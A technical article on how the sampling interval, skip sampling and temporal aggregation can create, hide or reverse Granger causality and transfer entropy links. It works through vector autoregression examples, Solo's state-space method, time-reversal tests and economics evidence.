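# How sampling rate and temporal aggregation distort Granger causality and transfer entropy

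## Granger causality, transfer entropy and the sampling interval

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much the past of one process helps to predict the future of another. Economists apply them to interest rates and output, neuroscientists to recordings from different parts of the brain, and physiologists to heartbeat and breathing. The idea began with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The economist Clive Granger gave it a testable form in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), and the physicist Thomas Schreiber restated it in terms of information theory in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000).

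Granger causality and transfer entropy are estimated from recorded data, so the results can depend on how often the process was sampled and whether each value is a momentary reading or an average over an interval. These two choices can create a predictive link that the underlying process lacks, hide one that it has, or reverse a link's apparent direction.

### The two measures

Take a source X and a target Y. To find the Granger causality (GC) from X to Y, an analyst fits two regressions, one of the target on its own past and one of the target on both pasts:

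y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + e(t)

y(t) = a′₁y(t−1) + a′₂y(t−2) + … + b₁x(t−1) + b₂x(t−2) + … + e′(t)

GC is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, ln[var(e) / var(e′)]. Extra information cannot worsen the best possible prediction, so GC is never negative, and it equals zero when the source's past does not improve the prediction.

Suppose the source x is a series of independent random draws with variance 1, and the target y copies it one step late with added noise, also of variance 1: y(t) = x(t−1) + e(t). The target's own past doesn't help predict it, so the first regression leaves an error variance of 2. The second regression includes the source's past and leaves only the noise, with variance 1. GC is therefore ln 2, about 0.69, from source to target and zero in the other direction.

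With finite data, the second regression fits slightly better by chance, so an estimated GC is nearly always positive. A finding of "directed flow", meaning non-zero GC or transfer entropy from source to target, therefore requires a significance test. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) note in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that such a test is easy for GC because the large-sample distribution of its estimate is known. They knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy.

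Transfer entropy (TE) replaces error variance with entropy, the average uncertainty about a value. It is a conditional mutual information: the information that the source's past gives about the target's next value, once the target's own past is known. With H for entropy,

TE(X→Y) = H(next y, given past y) − H(next y, given past y and past x).

Suppose the source is a fair coin tossed at every step, and the target copies the last toss correctly nine times in ten. The target's own past doesn't help predict its next value, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the last toss reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, and the transfer entropy is the difference, 0.53 bits.

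Barnett and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian processes, GC is exactly twice TE when both use natural logarithms (units called nats). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. TE is the difference between two such entropies, so the constants cancel and leave half the logarithm of the variance ratio, while GC is the full logarithm of that ratio.

The choice of logarithm can also cause confusion. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), for example, defines TE with base-2 logarithms, in bits. In the copying system above, the same link has a GC of 0.69 nats and a TE of 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits.

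GC and TE can disagree when the data are not Gaussian. For example, if the source takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at random with equal probability, and the target is the square of the source's last value, a linear regression finds no relation and GC is zero. But the source completely determines the target, and TE is 0.92 bits. Non-zero GC, however, implies non-zero TE.

### The vector autoregression

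Most of the exact results on sampling start from a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts every process from the recent past of all of them. With the current values stacked in a vector z(t), a VAR with p lags reads

z(t) = A₁z(t−1) + … + Aₚz(t−p) + ε(t).

Each A is a matrix of coefficients for one lag. The entry in the target's row and the source's column is the weight of the source's value at that lag in the target's present value. The noise ε(t) has a covariance matrix, usually written Σ. Its diagonal entries are the prediction error variances, and a non-zero off-diagonal entry means that the errors of two processes are correlated within the same time step (zero-lag correlation). The copying system has one lag, its only non-zero coefficient is a 1 in the target's row and the source's column, and Σ is the identity matrix.

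In a two-process VAR, GC from source to target is zero exactly when the source's coefficients in the target's equation are zero at every lag. But the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to the size of GC. If the source is given memory, x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + u(t) with u of variance 1, and the target's equation is unchanged, the coefficient is still 1 but GC rises from 0.69 to 0.86. This is because memory increases the source's variance, and the target's own past captures only part of the source's variation.

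This example also shows why the number of lags matters. The joint model of source and target needs only one lag, but predicting the target as well as possible from its own past takes infinitely many. Limiting the target-only model to one lag raises the GC from 0.86 to 0.90, because information already in the target's older values is then attributed to the source.

### Third processes, and what prediction leaves open

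Granger's general definition of causality compared predictions of the target from all the information in the universe with predictions from all of it except the source's. Granger called the use of all this information "completely unreal" and replaced it with a specified set of series, so any finding of causality depends on which series are included. If the analyst omits a third process that drives both source and target, spurious causality can appear.

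Conditional GC deals with this by including the third process's past in both regressions. Suppose a driver Z of independent draws reaches X after one step and Y after two. X and Y each have their own independent noise, and Z and both noise terms have variance 1. Because Z reaches X first, X's past helps to predict Y, and GC from X to Y is 0.29. Including Z's past in both regressions reduces it to zero. But this correction depends on how accurately Z is recorded. If the record has measurement noise of variance 1, a conditional GC of 0.12 remains, even though X does not influence Y.

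In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) include conditioning in the definition, so the source's past must still improve the prediction after the analyst conditions on the other available signals. Omitting this step causes more errors in larger networks. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) reports that on tree-shaped networks, TE without appropriate conditioning infers many links that do not exist.

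Even a result that conditions on every relevant variable is a claim about prediction. Granger wrote that the definition rests entirely on predictability, and Carlson and Shephard (2026) write in *When are time series predictions causal?* that Granger causality is "not really about causality, but about prediction". They need further assumptions about how a variable came to take its values before they can interpret a difference between two predictions as the effect of changing that variable.

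Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing the source helps predict the target from how much changing the source would change the target. They measured both in a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells in which each cell updates from its own state and its two neighbours'. For influence travelling one cell to the right, TE was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after conditioning on the other neighbour, while the interventional measure was 0.523 bits. Much of the gap comes from regions where the cells repeat a fixed cycle. There a cell's own past predicts it almost perfectly, so TE is almost zero. Flipping a neighbour would still change what the cell does next, so a TE of zero does not rule out a strong causal effect.

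The definition is also hard to apply to deterministic systems. Butler and colleagues give a pair of equations in which X drives Y but Y does not drive X, yet two successive values of Y are enough to calculate X. They expect GC to show a false link from Y to X, and a flexible but imperfect model might well produce one. Under the strict definition, however, Y cannot improve the prediction of X, because X's own past already predicts it without error. Granger had declared the theory irrelevant to non-random series largely for this reason.

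### Three clocks

The analysis involves three time scales. The system's delays are the times an influence takes to get from source to target. The sampling interval, Δ, is the time between successive recorded values. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the analyst tries to predict the target.

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) distinguishes the "system timescale" from the "measurement timescale" and allows for the ratio between them to be unknown. The prediction horizon is easier to overlook because standard practice sets it to one recording step. Halving the sampling rate then doubles the horizon, which changes the question being asked even if no one intended to change it.

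Suppose a source acts on its target after 10 milliseconds and the instrument records every 2 milliseconds. The delay is then five steps, so y(t) = x(t−5) + e(t), with independent source values and unit variances as before. For horizons up to five steps, the relevant source value has already been recorded, and GC is ln 2. At six steps, that value has not yet occurred, and GC is zero. The regression must also include enough lags. At a horizon of one step it needs five, so a model with three lags detects no influence. If the instrument records only every 20 milliseconds, the entire influence occurs between two readings.

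Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, define GC at any horizon by comparing the errors of predictions made that many steps ahead. When GC is not conditioned on other processes, zero GC at one step implies zero GC at every horizon. But GC can be zero at a longer horizon without being zero at one step, as the example shows. At very long horizons GC always approaches zero, because the past no longer helps prediction.

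Schreiber's own demonstration depends on the sampling interval in the same way. Schreiber took the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with apnoea, sampled twice a second, and found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a considerable range of measurement resolutions. Because the samples were half a second apart, this result concerns prediction half a second ahead. Schreiber also allowed that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

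### Skipping values and averaging them

Two common methods turn a fast record into a slow one. Skip sampling keeps only every m-th value. Temporal aggregation replaces each block of m values with its sum or average. In the table below, the target copies the source one step late, without noise (the 9 comes from a source value before the table begins).

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
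| Source | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Target | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

With m = 2 the two treatments give these records:

| Treatment | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Skip sampling (keep steps 2, 4, 6, 8) | 7, 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 8, 6 |
| Temporal aggregation (average pairs) | 4.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 |

In the skip-sampled record, the target contains only the source values that the source's own record omits. If the source's values are independent of one another, the two records show no dependence at all, even though the one-way link between the original series is perfect. Averaging preserves some of the link. The target's second average, 5.5, is the mean of a 7 from the source's first block and a 4 from its second. Part of the dependence therefore still runs from one block to the next, while part now falls within a single block.

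Both treatments are common in economics. A stock, such as the money supply or the national debt, has a value at each moment, and a quarterly series keeps one of those values per quarter. A flow, such as income or consumption, accumulates over time, and a quarterly figure is the total for the quarter. Mamingi (2017), in *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time*, complains that the terminology is confusing, since "temporal aggregation" sometimes covers both treatments and skip sampling is also called "systematic sampling" and "end-of-period sampling". Mamingi adds a mixed case, in which one variable is a stock and the other a flow, as when a study relates inventories to sales.

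Breitung and Swanson (2001), in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models*, warn that variables linked by GC in daily data may show no such link in monthly data, and vice versa. They scale their block sums by the square root of the block length, where others take plain averages. This does not affect GC, because a ratio of variances does not depend on the units of measurement. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) applied both skipping and averaging to simulated data with a known one-way link. Standard GC was less robust than two variants that compare the flow in opposite directions.

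### Granger's warning

Granger described the problem in 1969, when he introduced the method. He observed that a model with purely lagged influences might suffice for monthly data but fail for quarterly data from the same economy. When the sampling period is too long to show the details, he wrote, "a simple causal mechanism can appear to be a feedback mechanism".

The sentence could be a warning that one-way influence can look mutual, since the same paper defines feedback a page later as causation in both directions. Barnett and Seth instead take it to mean feedback within a single time step. The surrounding passage favours their reading because it concerns models with same-period effects. Granger's worked case also fits, because when one series causes another with a lag of one unit and the analyst samples every two, the link appears instantaneous. The source must have some memory for this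 to happen; otherwise the link vanishes, as in the table. Both false mutual influence and false instantaneous links occur in practice. Besides slow recording, Granger named too narrow a set of variables as the other common cause of apparent instantaneous causality.

Anyone running or judging such an analysis therefore has four questions to answer, in this order, since each answer limits the next.

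1. What did the instrument record? The answer should cover whether each value is a momentary reading, a sum or an average, whether source and target had the same treatment, and which possible common drivers are missing.
2. At what interval did it record, and how does that compare with the delays that the system could plausibly have? If the delays are unknown, the analyst should say so.
3. For what horizon is the prediction, in seconds or months rather than in steps? Two studies that both predict "one step ahead" at different sampling rates have measured different quantities.
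4. For what verdict? Detecting some flow asks least of the data. Ranking two directions asks more, and a verdict that needs flow to be absent, such as a claim that a system is autonomous of its environment, is the most exposed, because slow recording can produce the absence on its own.

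## What keeping every m-th sample does to a known system

An analyst who knows the fine-scale process exactly can calculate the effect of skip sampling without data or estimation error. The calculation also shows how the false, missing and reversed links described earlier arise.

### The rule for a first-order system

The simplest case is a VAR with one lag, z(t) = Az(t−1) + ε(t), with noise covariance Σ. Substituting the same equation for z(t−1) gives

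z(t) = A²z(t−2) + Aε(t−1) + ε(t).

This links each value to the one two steps earlier, so it describes a record of every second value. Repeating the substitution gives the rule for any m. The slow record is again a first-order VAR, with coefficient matrix Aᵐ and noise covariance

Σₘ = Σ + AΣAᵀ + A²Σ(A²)ᵀ + … + Aᵐ⁻¹Σ(Aᵐ⁻¹)ᵀ,

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix.

Each entry of Aᵐ adds up all the routes by which one value can affect another m steps later. The sum Σₘ combines the effects of shocks that arrived during the skipped steps. A shock to the source in a skipped step can reach the target before the next kept sample, so the subsampled record can have zero-lag correlation even when the original noise had none.

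With only two processes, the Cayley–Hamilton theorem implies that Aᵐ = fA + gI, where I is the identity matrix and f and g are numbers that depend on m. Skip sampling therefore multiplies both cross-coefficients (source to target, and target to source) by the same factor f, which for m = 2 is the sum of A's two diagonal entries. So in a first-order pair with links both ways, skip sampling can delete only both links or neither.

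### Solo's method for the general case

Systems with more lags need more machinery, because the slow record is then usually not a VAR with finitely many lags. Earlier work had derived skip-sampled models only for single series of first or second order. Solo (2015), in *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures*, gave a general procedure based on a state-space model, in which a vector s(t), the state, carries everything in the past that matters for the future:

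s(t+1) = Fs(t) + Bε(t)

z(t) = Cs(t) + ε(t).

Any stationary VAR fits this form. For a first-order VAR, the state is the forecast Az(t−1), so F and B both equal A, and C is the identity.

1. Replace F with Fᵐ and leave C alone, because skipping values changes how far the state moves between readings but not how the readings depend on it.
2. Add up the shocks from the skipped steps. Their covariance is the sum of FⁱBΣBᵀ(Fⁱ)ᵀ for i from 0 to m−1, and their covariance with the noise in the current reading is Fᵐ⁻¹BΣ.
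3. Solve a Riccati equation, a standard matrix equation with reliable numerical solvers. Its solution gives the error covariance of the best prediction from the slow past of both processes.
4. Remove the source from the readings, keep the state equation as it is, and solve again. This gives the target's error variance when the source's past is unavailable.
5. Compute GC from the target's two error variances.

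Step 4 replaces the common practice of fitting a separate regression to the target alone. When the analyst breaks GC down by frequency, separate fits can produce negative values, though the true values are never negative. Solo also points out that any recorded set of series is part of a larger system, and that part of a VAR is generally not a VAR. Solo considers this a strong argument against using VARs at all. Barnett and Seth also prefer state-space models for subsampled neural data.

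For two processes with one lag, the second Riccati equation reduces to a quadratic and Solo obtains a closed formula. Let b be the source's coefficient in the target's equation and c the source's coefficient on its own last value. Write v for the target's noise variance, w for the source's, and k for the covariance between the two. Then

ξ = b²(vw − k²)/v²

d = c − bk/v

GC = ln{½[1 + ξ + d² + √((1 + ξ + d²)² − 4d²)]}.

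ξ measures how much the source's own fresh noise contributes to the target, relative to the target's noise. GC is at least ln(1 + ξ), and exceeds it when the source has memory, which enters the formula through d. For the earlier copying system with source memory 0.8, ξ = 1 and d = 0.8, and the formula gives the same GC of 0.86. Putting the entries of Aᵐ and Σₘ into the formula gives GC for any m.

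### A link that vanishes and a ranking that flips

Two constructed examples show how much can change between m = 1 and m = 2. In both, the noise terms have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

In the first, y influences x and x does not influence y:

x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + 0.4y(t−1) + ε₁(t)

y(t) = −0.5y(t−1) + ε₂(t).

| m | Coefficient of y in x's equation | GC from y to x | Zero-lag correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
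| 1 | 0.4 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.009 | −0.14 |

At m = 2 the link from y to x disappears because its two routes cancel. If y acts on x in the first step and the effect persists in x through the second, the contribution is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If y's value persists through the first step and acts on x in the second, the contribution is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. The directed flow is then exactly zero, so more data sampled at this rate can't recover it. A zero-lag correlation between x and y remains, but it has no direction.

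The same cancellation occurs at every even m. At m = 3 the link returns but is very weak. At the full rate, a one-lag test at the 5 per cent level needs roughly 45 values for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link. At m = 3 it needs roughly 900 retained values, or 2,700 steps of the original process. An analyst who tried only m = 2 and m = 3 would probably conclude that y has no influence on x.

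The second example has influence in both directions:

x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + 0.5y(t−1) + ε₁(t)

y(t) = 0.3x(t−1) + 0.1y(t−1) + ε₂(t).

| m | GC from y to x | GC from x to y | Noise variance of x | Noise variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 1.89 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.194 | 2.72 | 1.20 |

At full rate y is the stronger source, and at half rate x is. The reversal comes from the noise, since both cross-coefficients shrink by the same factor of 0.9, from 0.5 to 0.45 and from 0.3 to 0.27. Shocks to x decay slowly, so those from the skipped step nearly double its error variance, and y's contribution becomes small by comparison. Much less noise accumulates in y, where shocks decay quickly, so the contribution from x still stands out.

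More generally, slow sampling tends to reduce the measured flow into persistent processes, because they accumulate more unexplained noise between readings. So when a slowly sampled record shows a persistent variable driving a short-lived one, the ranking of the two directions could be an effect of the sampling interval.

### When the absence of flow survives

Subsampling did not create spurious flow in either example. In the first, the matrix A is triangular, with a zero where the influence of x on y would be. Keeping every m-th sample of a first-order VAR gives another first-order VAR with coefficient matrix A^m, which has the same zero. GC from x to y therefore stays at zero for every m, even if the noise is correlated.

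This is because y is a first-order process on its own. Its latest recorded value contains everything its past can contribute to predicting its future. Skipped values of y would add nothing, so a second series that carries traces of them adds nothing either. This result depends on recording both processes in full and without measurement noise, and it fails under averaging. It can also fail when a third process goes unrecorded, as in the three-variable chains discussed later in connection with recovering fast links.

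Solo offers a more general condition. Following earlier work by Caines, Solo calls the absence of flow from y to x "strong" if both GC and the zero-lag correlation are zero, and "weak" if only GC is zero. Solo proves that strong absence survives skip sampling, but weak absence in general does not. Barnett and Seth repeat the conclusion that only strong causality remains undistorted.

The second half is correct, and a small constructed example shows how it works. Let x need two of its own past values, and let y be pure noise that is correlated with the noise in x:

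x(t) = 1.2x(t−1) − 0.8x(t−2) + e(t)

y(t) = u(t), where u and e have variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

At the full sampling rate, y's past does not improve predictions of x, because x's own past already contains anything y's past reveals about earlier shocks. When the analyst keeps only every second value, the record of x lacks the intermediate value needed to predict the next one. The current y provides information about the current shock e, which helps estimate the missing value when combined with the recorded values of x. GC from y to x therefore rises from 0 to about 0.083.

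The first half of the theorem, however, fails as stated. Keep the same equation for x, make the noise terms uncorrelated, and let y copy x one step late:

y(t) = x(t−1) + u(t).

Now there is no flow from y to x and no zero-lag correlation, so the absence of flow is strong in Solo's sense. Yet at m = 2 each recorded y is a noisy copy of the x value that sampling skipped. Adding y's past to the prediction of x cuts the error variance from 2.86 to 2.72, a spurious GC of about 0.048. A standard significance test on 2,000 retained values would almost certainly detect it.

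Solo's proof treats the prediction errors of the slow x series as uncorrelated with all earlier shocks. They are uncorrelated with earlier recorded values of x, but those values do not fully determine the shocks in the skipped steps, and later values of x can still contain information about those shocks.

Spurious flow can therefore appear after skipping even when the fast process has no zero-lag correlation. A safer test is whether the target's skipped values would have improved its prediction. If so, any other series that contains information about those values can look like a source, and the series that the target drives are the obvious candidates.

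### Solo's four feedback systems

Solo asks whether one-way flow in a slow record means that the fast process was also one-way, and considers this more important than whether an absence of GC survives subsampling. To answer the question, Solo built two-variable first-order systems by choosing the eigenvalues of A, the noise correlation and a lower bound on GC in each direction, then solving for the coefficients. The table gives GC for four of these systems. Every entry comes from the procedure above, so none contains sampling error.

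| System and direction | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, y to x | 1.376 | 1.657 | 1.408 | 0.994 | 0.551 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 1, x to y | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.287 | 0.319 | 0.293 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2, y to x | 0.930 | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.620 | 0.418 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 2, x to y | 1.048 | 1.824 | 2.006 | 1.527 | 0.751 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 3, y to x | 1.487 | 0.051 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
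| 3, x to y | 1.685 | 0.167 | 0.638 | 0.467 | 0.289 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| 4, y to x | 0.023 | 0.284 | 0.381 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.407 | 0.168 |
| 4, x to y | 2.937 | 2.384 | 1.617 | 1.019 | 0.372 | 0.453 | 0.178 |

The results for System 3 answer Solo's question. At the full sampling rate, its flows in the two directions are nearly equal, but the ratio between them is already above three at m = 2 and about 14 at m = 40. An analyst with limited data at that rate could easily find only the flow from x to y significant and report a one-way link. System 4 shows the opposite change, from almost one-way flow at the full rate to flows of similar size in both directions by m = 10.

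In system 1 the same direction stays stronger, though the ratio between the two GC values falls from about 7 to 2 by m = 10. In system 2 the GC from x to y nearly doubles before it declines, so a larger GC in slower data does not mean that the slower rate is closer to the truth. Solo labels this example a reversal, but x to y is already the stronger direction at m = 1. The stronger direction does not reverse in any of the four printed tables, so the constructed example above is needed to show that it can.

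The irregular patterns follow from the common factor f. The eigenvalues of A in systems 1 and 2 describe an oscillation with a half-turn of about 31 steps, and system 1 also changes sign at every step. After a half-turn, the system is close to a shrunken copy of its earlier state, with or without a sign change. Each process's own past value then predicts it about as well as the pair does, so GC almost disappears in both directions. By m = 40 the oscillation is past the half-turn and some flow returns. In system 3 one eigenvalue is −0.7, so f alternates between smaller and larger values, which produces the jump from m = 2 to m = 3. A single slow sampling rate can therefore give near-zero GC by coincidence, and comparing two or three neighbouring rates is an easy way to detect this.

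Solo's first column is best read as approximate. Applying the closed formula to the printed matrices changes most entries by less than a tenth, but the 0.023 in system 4 should be about 0.06. In system 3 the recomputed values are 1.58 and 1.53, so the two directions are still nearly equal, but which is larger depends on rounding. Neither correction affects the pattern at larger m.

Solo concludes from these systems that GC "cannot be reliably discerned from subsampled data". The tables justify that conclusion for the relative strength of GC in feedback systems, but they provide less evidence about whether subsampled data can reveal the direction of a one-way link.

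### Net flow and time reversal

*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* tried that task and got much better results. It used two statistics besides standard GC. Net GC is the GC in one direction minus the GC in the other. The time-reversal statistic is the net GC of the original record minus the net GC of the record played backwards. If x really leads y, reversing the record should weaken the apparent flow from x to y.

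Time reversal was originally meant to deal with measurement noise. When two sensors pick up different mixtures of the same independent signals, GC can show flow between them. But such mixtures have the same lagged covariances forwards and backwards, so subtracting the net GC of the reversed data from that of the original gives zero.

*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* proved that the statistic also works for a real link that is linear and one-way, provided the noise terms are uncorrelated.

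1. A single series has the same autocovariances in both time directions, so its own-past prediction error doesn't change on reversal. Only the errors of the joint model matter.
2. Suppose only x influences y. Forwards, y's past is no help in predicting x. Backwards it may help, so the error variance of x stays the same or falls.
3. The determinant of the joint error covariance matrix is the same in both directions. With uncorrelated forward noise, a smaller error for x therefore requires a larger error for y. Backwards, x has become easier to predict and y harder.

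Skip sampling usually creates zero-lag correlation, in which case this proof doesn't cover the slow record, even if it covers the fast process. The paper therefore tested skip sampling on simulated fifth-order systems with random coefficients, in which x influenced y but not the reverse and the noise was uncorrelated. It kept series of 2,000 points after skipping and repeated each setting 300 times. Neither net GC nor time reversal gave spurious causality.

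These results are compatible with Solo's because the test systems differ. Solo designed systems with feedback, strong persistence and correlated noise, and compared the strength of causality in each direction. In the simulations, one direction had no true causality, and an error meant identifying that direction as the stronger one. With net GC, this error occurs only when the spurious flow exceeds what subsampling leaves of the real flow.

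The late-copying system above shows why this is uncommon. At m = 2 its spurious GC from y to x is 0.048, while the real GC from x to y has fallen from 1.05 at full rate to only 0.65. A standard test of each direction would report feedback, but net GC would correctly point from x to y. Random coefficients rarely produce exact cancellations, so the simulations give little information about carefully balanced systems such as the one whose link vanished. Time reversal fails completely on that system at m = 2, because its slow record has the same statistics forward and backward in time.

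It is less clear whether time reversal helps with feedback, which the 2015 paper left to future work. In the example whose ranking flipped, the time-reversal statistic favours y as the source by 0.270 at m = 1 and still by 0.155 at m = 2, where net GC has switched to x. No theorem guarantees the same for other examples. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026), which uses time reversal on pairs of signals that appear to influence each other, calls it "a heuristic check" when there are several signals or possible feedback.

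### Unequal transfer entropy without an arrow of time

Net GC and time reversal can also give conflicting results before any values are skipped. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026) gives a process that is exactly time-reversible (its statistics are the same forwards and backwards) but has unequal transfer entropies. Its two series each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.3, and their lag-one autocorrelations are 0.5 and 0.2. The lag-one cross-covariance is the same in both directions (Bhandari's figures imply 0.1).

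TE is 0.00183 nats into the more persistent series and 0.00092 nats into the other. The two values differ because each TE conditions on the past of its own target series, and unequal persistence is enough to make them unequal. Keeping every second value leaves the process reversible, and the one-lag TEs are still unequal, at about 0.00073 and 0.00044 nats.

These amounts are tiny, but Bhandari also built a three-series reversible system in which the effect is easy to detect. Standard Granger tests found at least one significant directed link in all 200 samples of 800 observations, even after correction for the six tests. Bhandari's reversal test, which compares the record with versions in which randomly chosen blocks run backwards, rejected reversibility in 3 per cent of samples. When Bhandari added a circulating component that left the same-time covariances unchanged, the reversal test rejected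 reversibility in every sample.

The Granger tests correctly identified predictive relationships, but the larger of two predictive flows does not necessarily show the direction of influence. Two GCs or TEs can differ because one process leads the other, because one is more persistent or, as the flipped ranking showed, because of the sampling interval. It is therefore sensible to compare the persistence of the two series before ranking the directions.

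Time reversal can fail too. Bhandari's measure is the difference between the two lagged covariances, so equal influences in opposite directions can cancel. Differences in recording time also appear as a direction of influence. In one of Bhandari's systems, three markets respond to the same stream of news but record their closing prices at different hours, and the measure shows a strong arrow although no market influences another.

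The measure also depends on the sampling interval. Bhandari varied the speed of a system without changing its same-time covariances. The measured asymmetry was 0.074 when disturbances took 2.8 sampling intervals to halve, peaked at 0.150 when they took about 0.7, and fell to 0.0003 when they took about a twentieth of an interval. A slowly sampled record that looks reversible is therefore evidence of reversibility only if the system's timescale is close enough to the sampling interval for asymmetry to be detectable.

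## What averaging over time does: evidence from economics

When one series only follows another that is a first-order process, skip sampling can't make the follower appear to lead, but averaging can. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s because many of their series are totals or averages.

An analyst has to check how each series was recorded, because the usual labels of stock (read at an instant) and flow (accumulated over a period) can mislead. Money is a stock, but the monthly figures for M1, a narrow measure of the US money supply, are averages of daily values. *Estimating Integrated Higher-Order Continuous Time Autoregressions with an Application to Money-Income Causality* (Harvey and Stock, 1989) therefore treats M1 as a flow.

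### The extra moving-average term

Christiano and Eichenbaum (1986), in *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics*, showed the effect of averaging with the yen–dollar exchange rate from 1974 to 1986. The correlation between successive monthly changes was 0.34 with monthly averages but only 0.10 with month-end rates, which is not clearly different from zero given a standard error of 0.08. An analyst with only the averages would wrongly conclude that past changes in the exchange rate help to predict the next one.

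Stock (1987) explains why in a comment also titled *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics*. The changes in the monthly average from May to June and from June to July both contain June's daily movements, so they are correlated even if the daily movements are independent. Holbrook Working calculated in 1960 that this correlation is one quarter for a continuously moving random walk, which is compatible with the estimate of 0.34.

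In a model of the averaged series, the shared shocks appear as a moving-average term, meaning that the present value depends directly on an earlier shock as well as the current one. Christiano and Eichenbaum show that a continuous-time process of order p has up to p − 1 such terms when sampled at instants and p when averaged. Averaging can therefore add a moving-average term to a first-order process, which has none when sampled at instants. The latest average then no longer contains all the information in the series' past that would help predict its next value, and a second series may supply some of it.

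### A delayed copy that appears to lead

A constructed example shows how this produces flow in the wrong direction. Let y have some memory, and let x copy it one step later:

y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + e(t), where e has variance 1

x(t) = y(t−1).

All the influence runs from y to x. At the full rate, x's past doesn't help predict y because it contains only older values of y.

When both series are summed in pairs, the next sum of y is 0.75 times the last value in the latest pair, plus 1.5 times the first new shock, plus the second new shock. If the analyst knew that last value, the error variance would be 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. But the analyst sees only the sum, and a sum of 4 could be 3 followed by 1 or 1 followed by 3. The predicted next sum would be 0.75 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The best prediction from the past sums of y alone has an error variance of 3.427.

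The copy provides the missing information because each pair in x contains y's values shifted by one step. Subtracting x's latest sum from y's leaves the last value in y's latest pair minus the last value in the pair before. Adding up these differences gives y's last value relative to the last value in any earlier pair. Since y averages zero over a long record, this determines the last value itself. The error variance falls from 3.427 to 3.25, which gives a spurious GC from x to y of ln(3.427/3.25), or about 0.053.

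Keeping only every second value of the same system (skip sampling) creates no reverse flow from x to y. The record includes y's last value, and the error variance for y is 1.25 with or without x. The real link from y to x remains, with a GC of 0.22.

For longer blocks, the same calculation gives:

| Steps per block | Spurious GC, x to y | Real GC, y to x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | 1.232 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.731 |
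| 4 | 0.065 | 0.508 |
| 12 | 0.028 | 0.130 |

The spurious flow is always smaller than the real flow, but it grows from 4 per cent of the real flow to 21 per cent. If each step is a month, the spurious GC is more than twice as large with quarterly totals as with annual totals. *The Distortionary Effects Of Temporal Aggregation On Granger Causality* similarly concludes, from theoretical covariances and simulations, that low levels of aggregation tend to produce the most misleading results. At high levels, most of the causal information ends up in zero-lag correlation.

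The treatment of the target matters most here. If the analyst sums x but keeps every second value of y, the spurious GC is zero. If the analyst sums y and keeps every second value of x, the spurious GC is 0.053 again, and it is easier to detect because one lag of each series is enough. Subtracting x's latest value from y's latest sum gives y's last value exactly. With both series summed, a one-lag regression gives a GC of only 0.024, and a test at the 5 per cent level needs roughly 330 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

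### How far skip sampling helps

Christopher Sims warned in 1971 that temporal aggregation can make one-way causality look mutual. Christiano and Eichenbaum explain that another series can supply information missing from the target's record, as also happens when values are skipped. Geweke's *Temporal Aggregation in the Multiple Regression Model* (1978) studied the same problem for regressions more generally and found that macroeconomists could gain a lot from more frequent data, even within the usual range of recording intervals.

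Tiao and Wei published a similar result on false feedback in 1976. *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) restates it and attributes the feedback to aggregation compressing lagged relations into a single interval. Compression explains zero-lag correlation, but not why x's past would help predict y. In the delayed-copy example, x's past helps because summing hides y's last value.

In 1982, Wei compared aggregation with skip sampling for stationary series, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. According to *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality?* (Rajaguru, O'Neill and Abeysinghe, 2018), Wei found that aggregation can turn a one-way link into a two-way one, while skip sampling weakens the link but keeps its direction. The paper also cites simulations by Cunningham and Vilasuso in which aggregation was two to ten times more likely than skip sampling to miss a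 real link.

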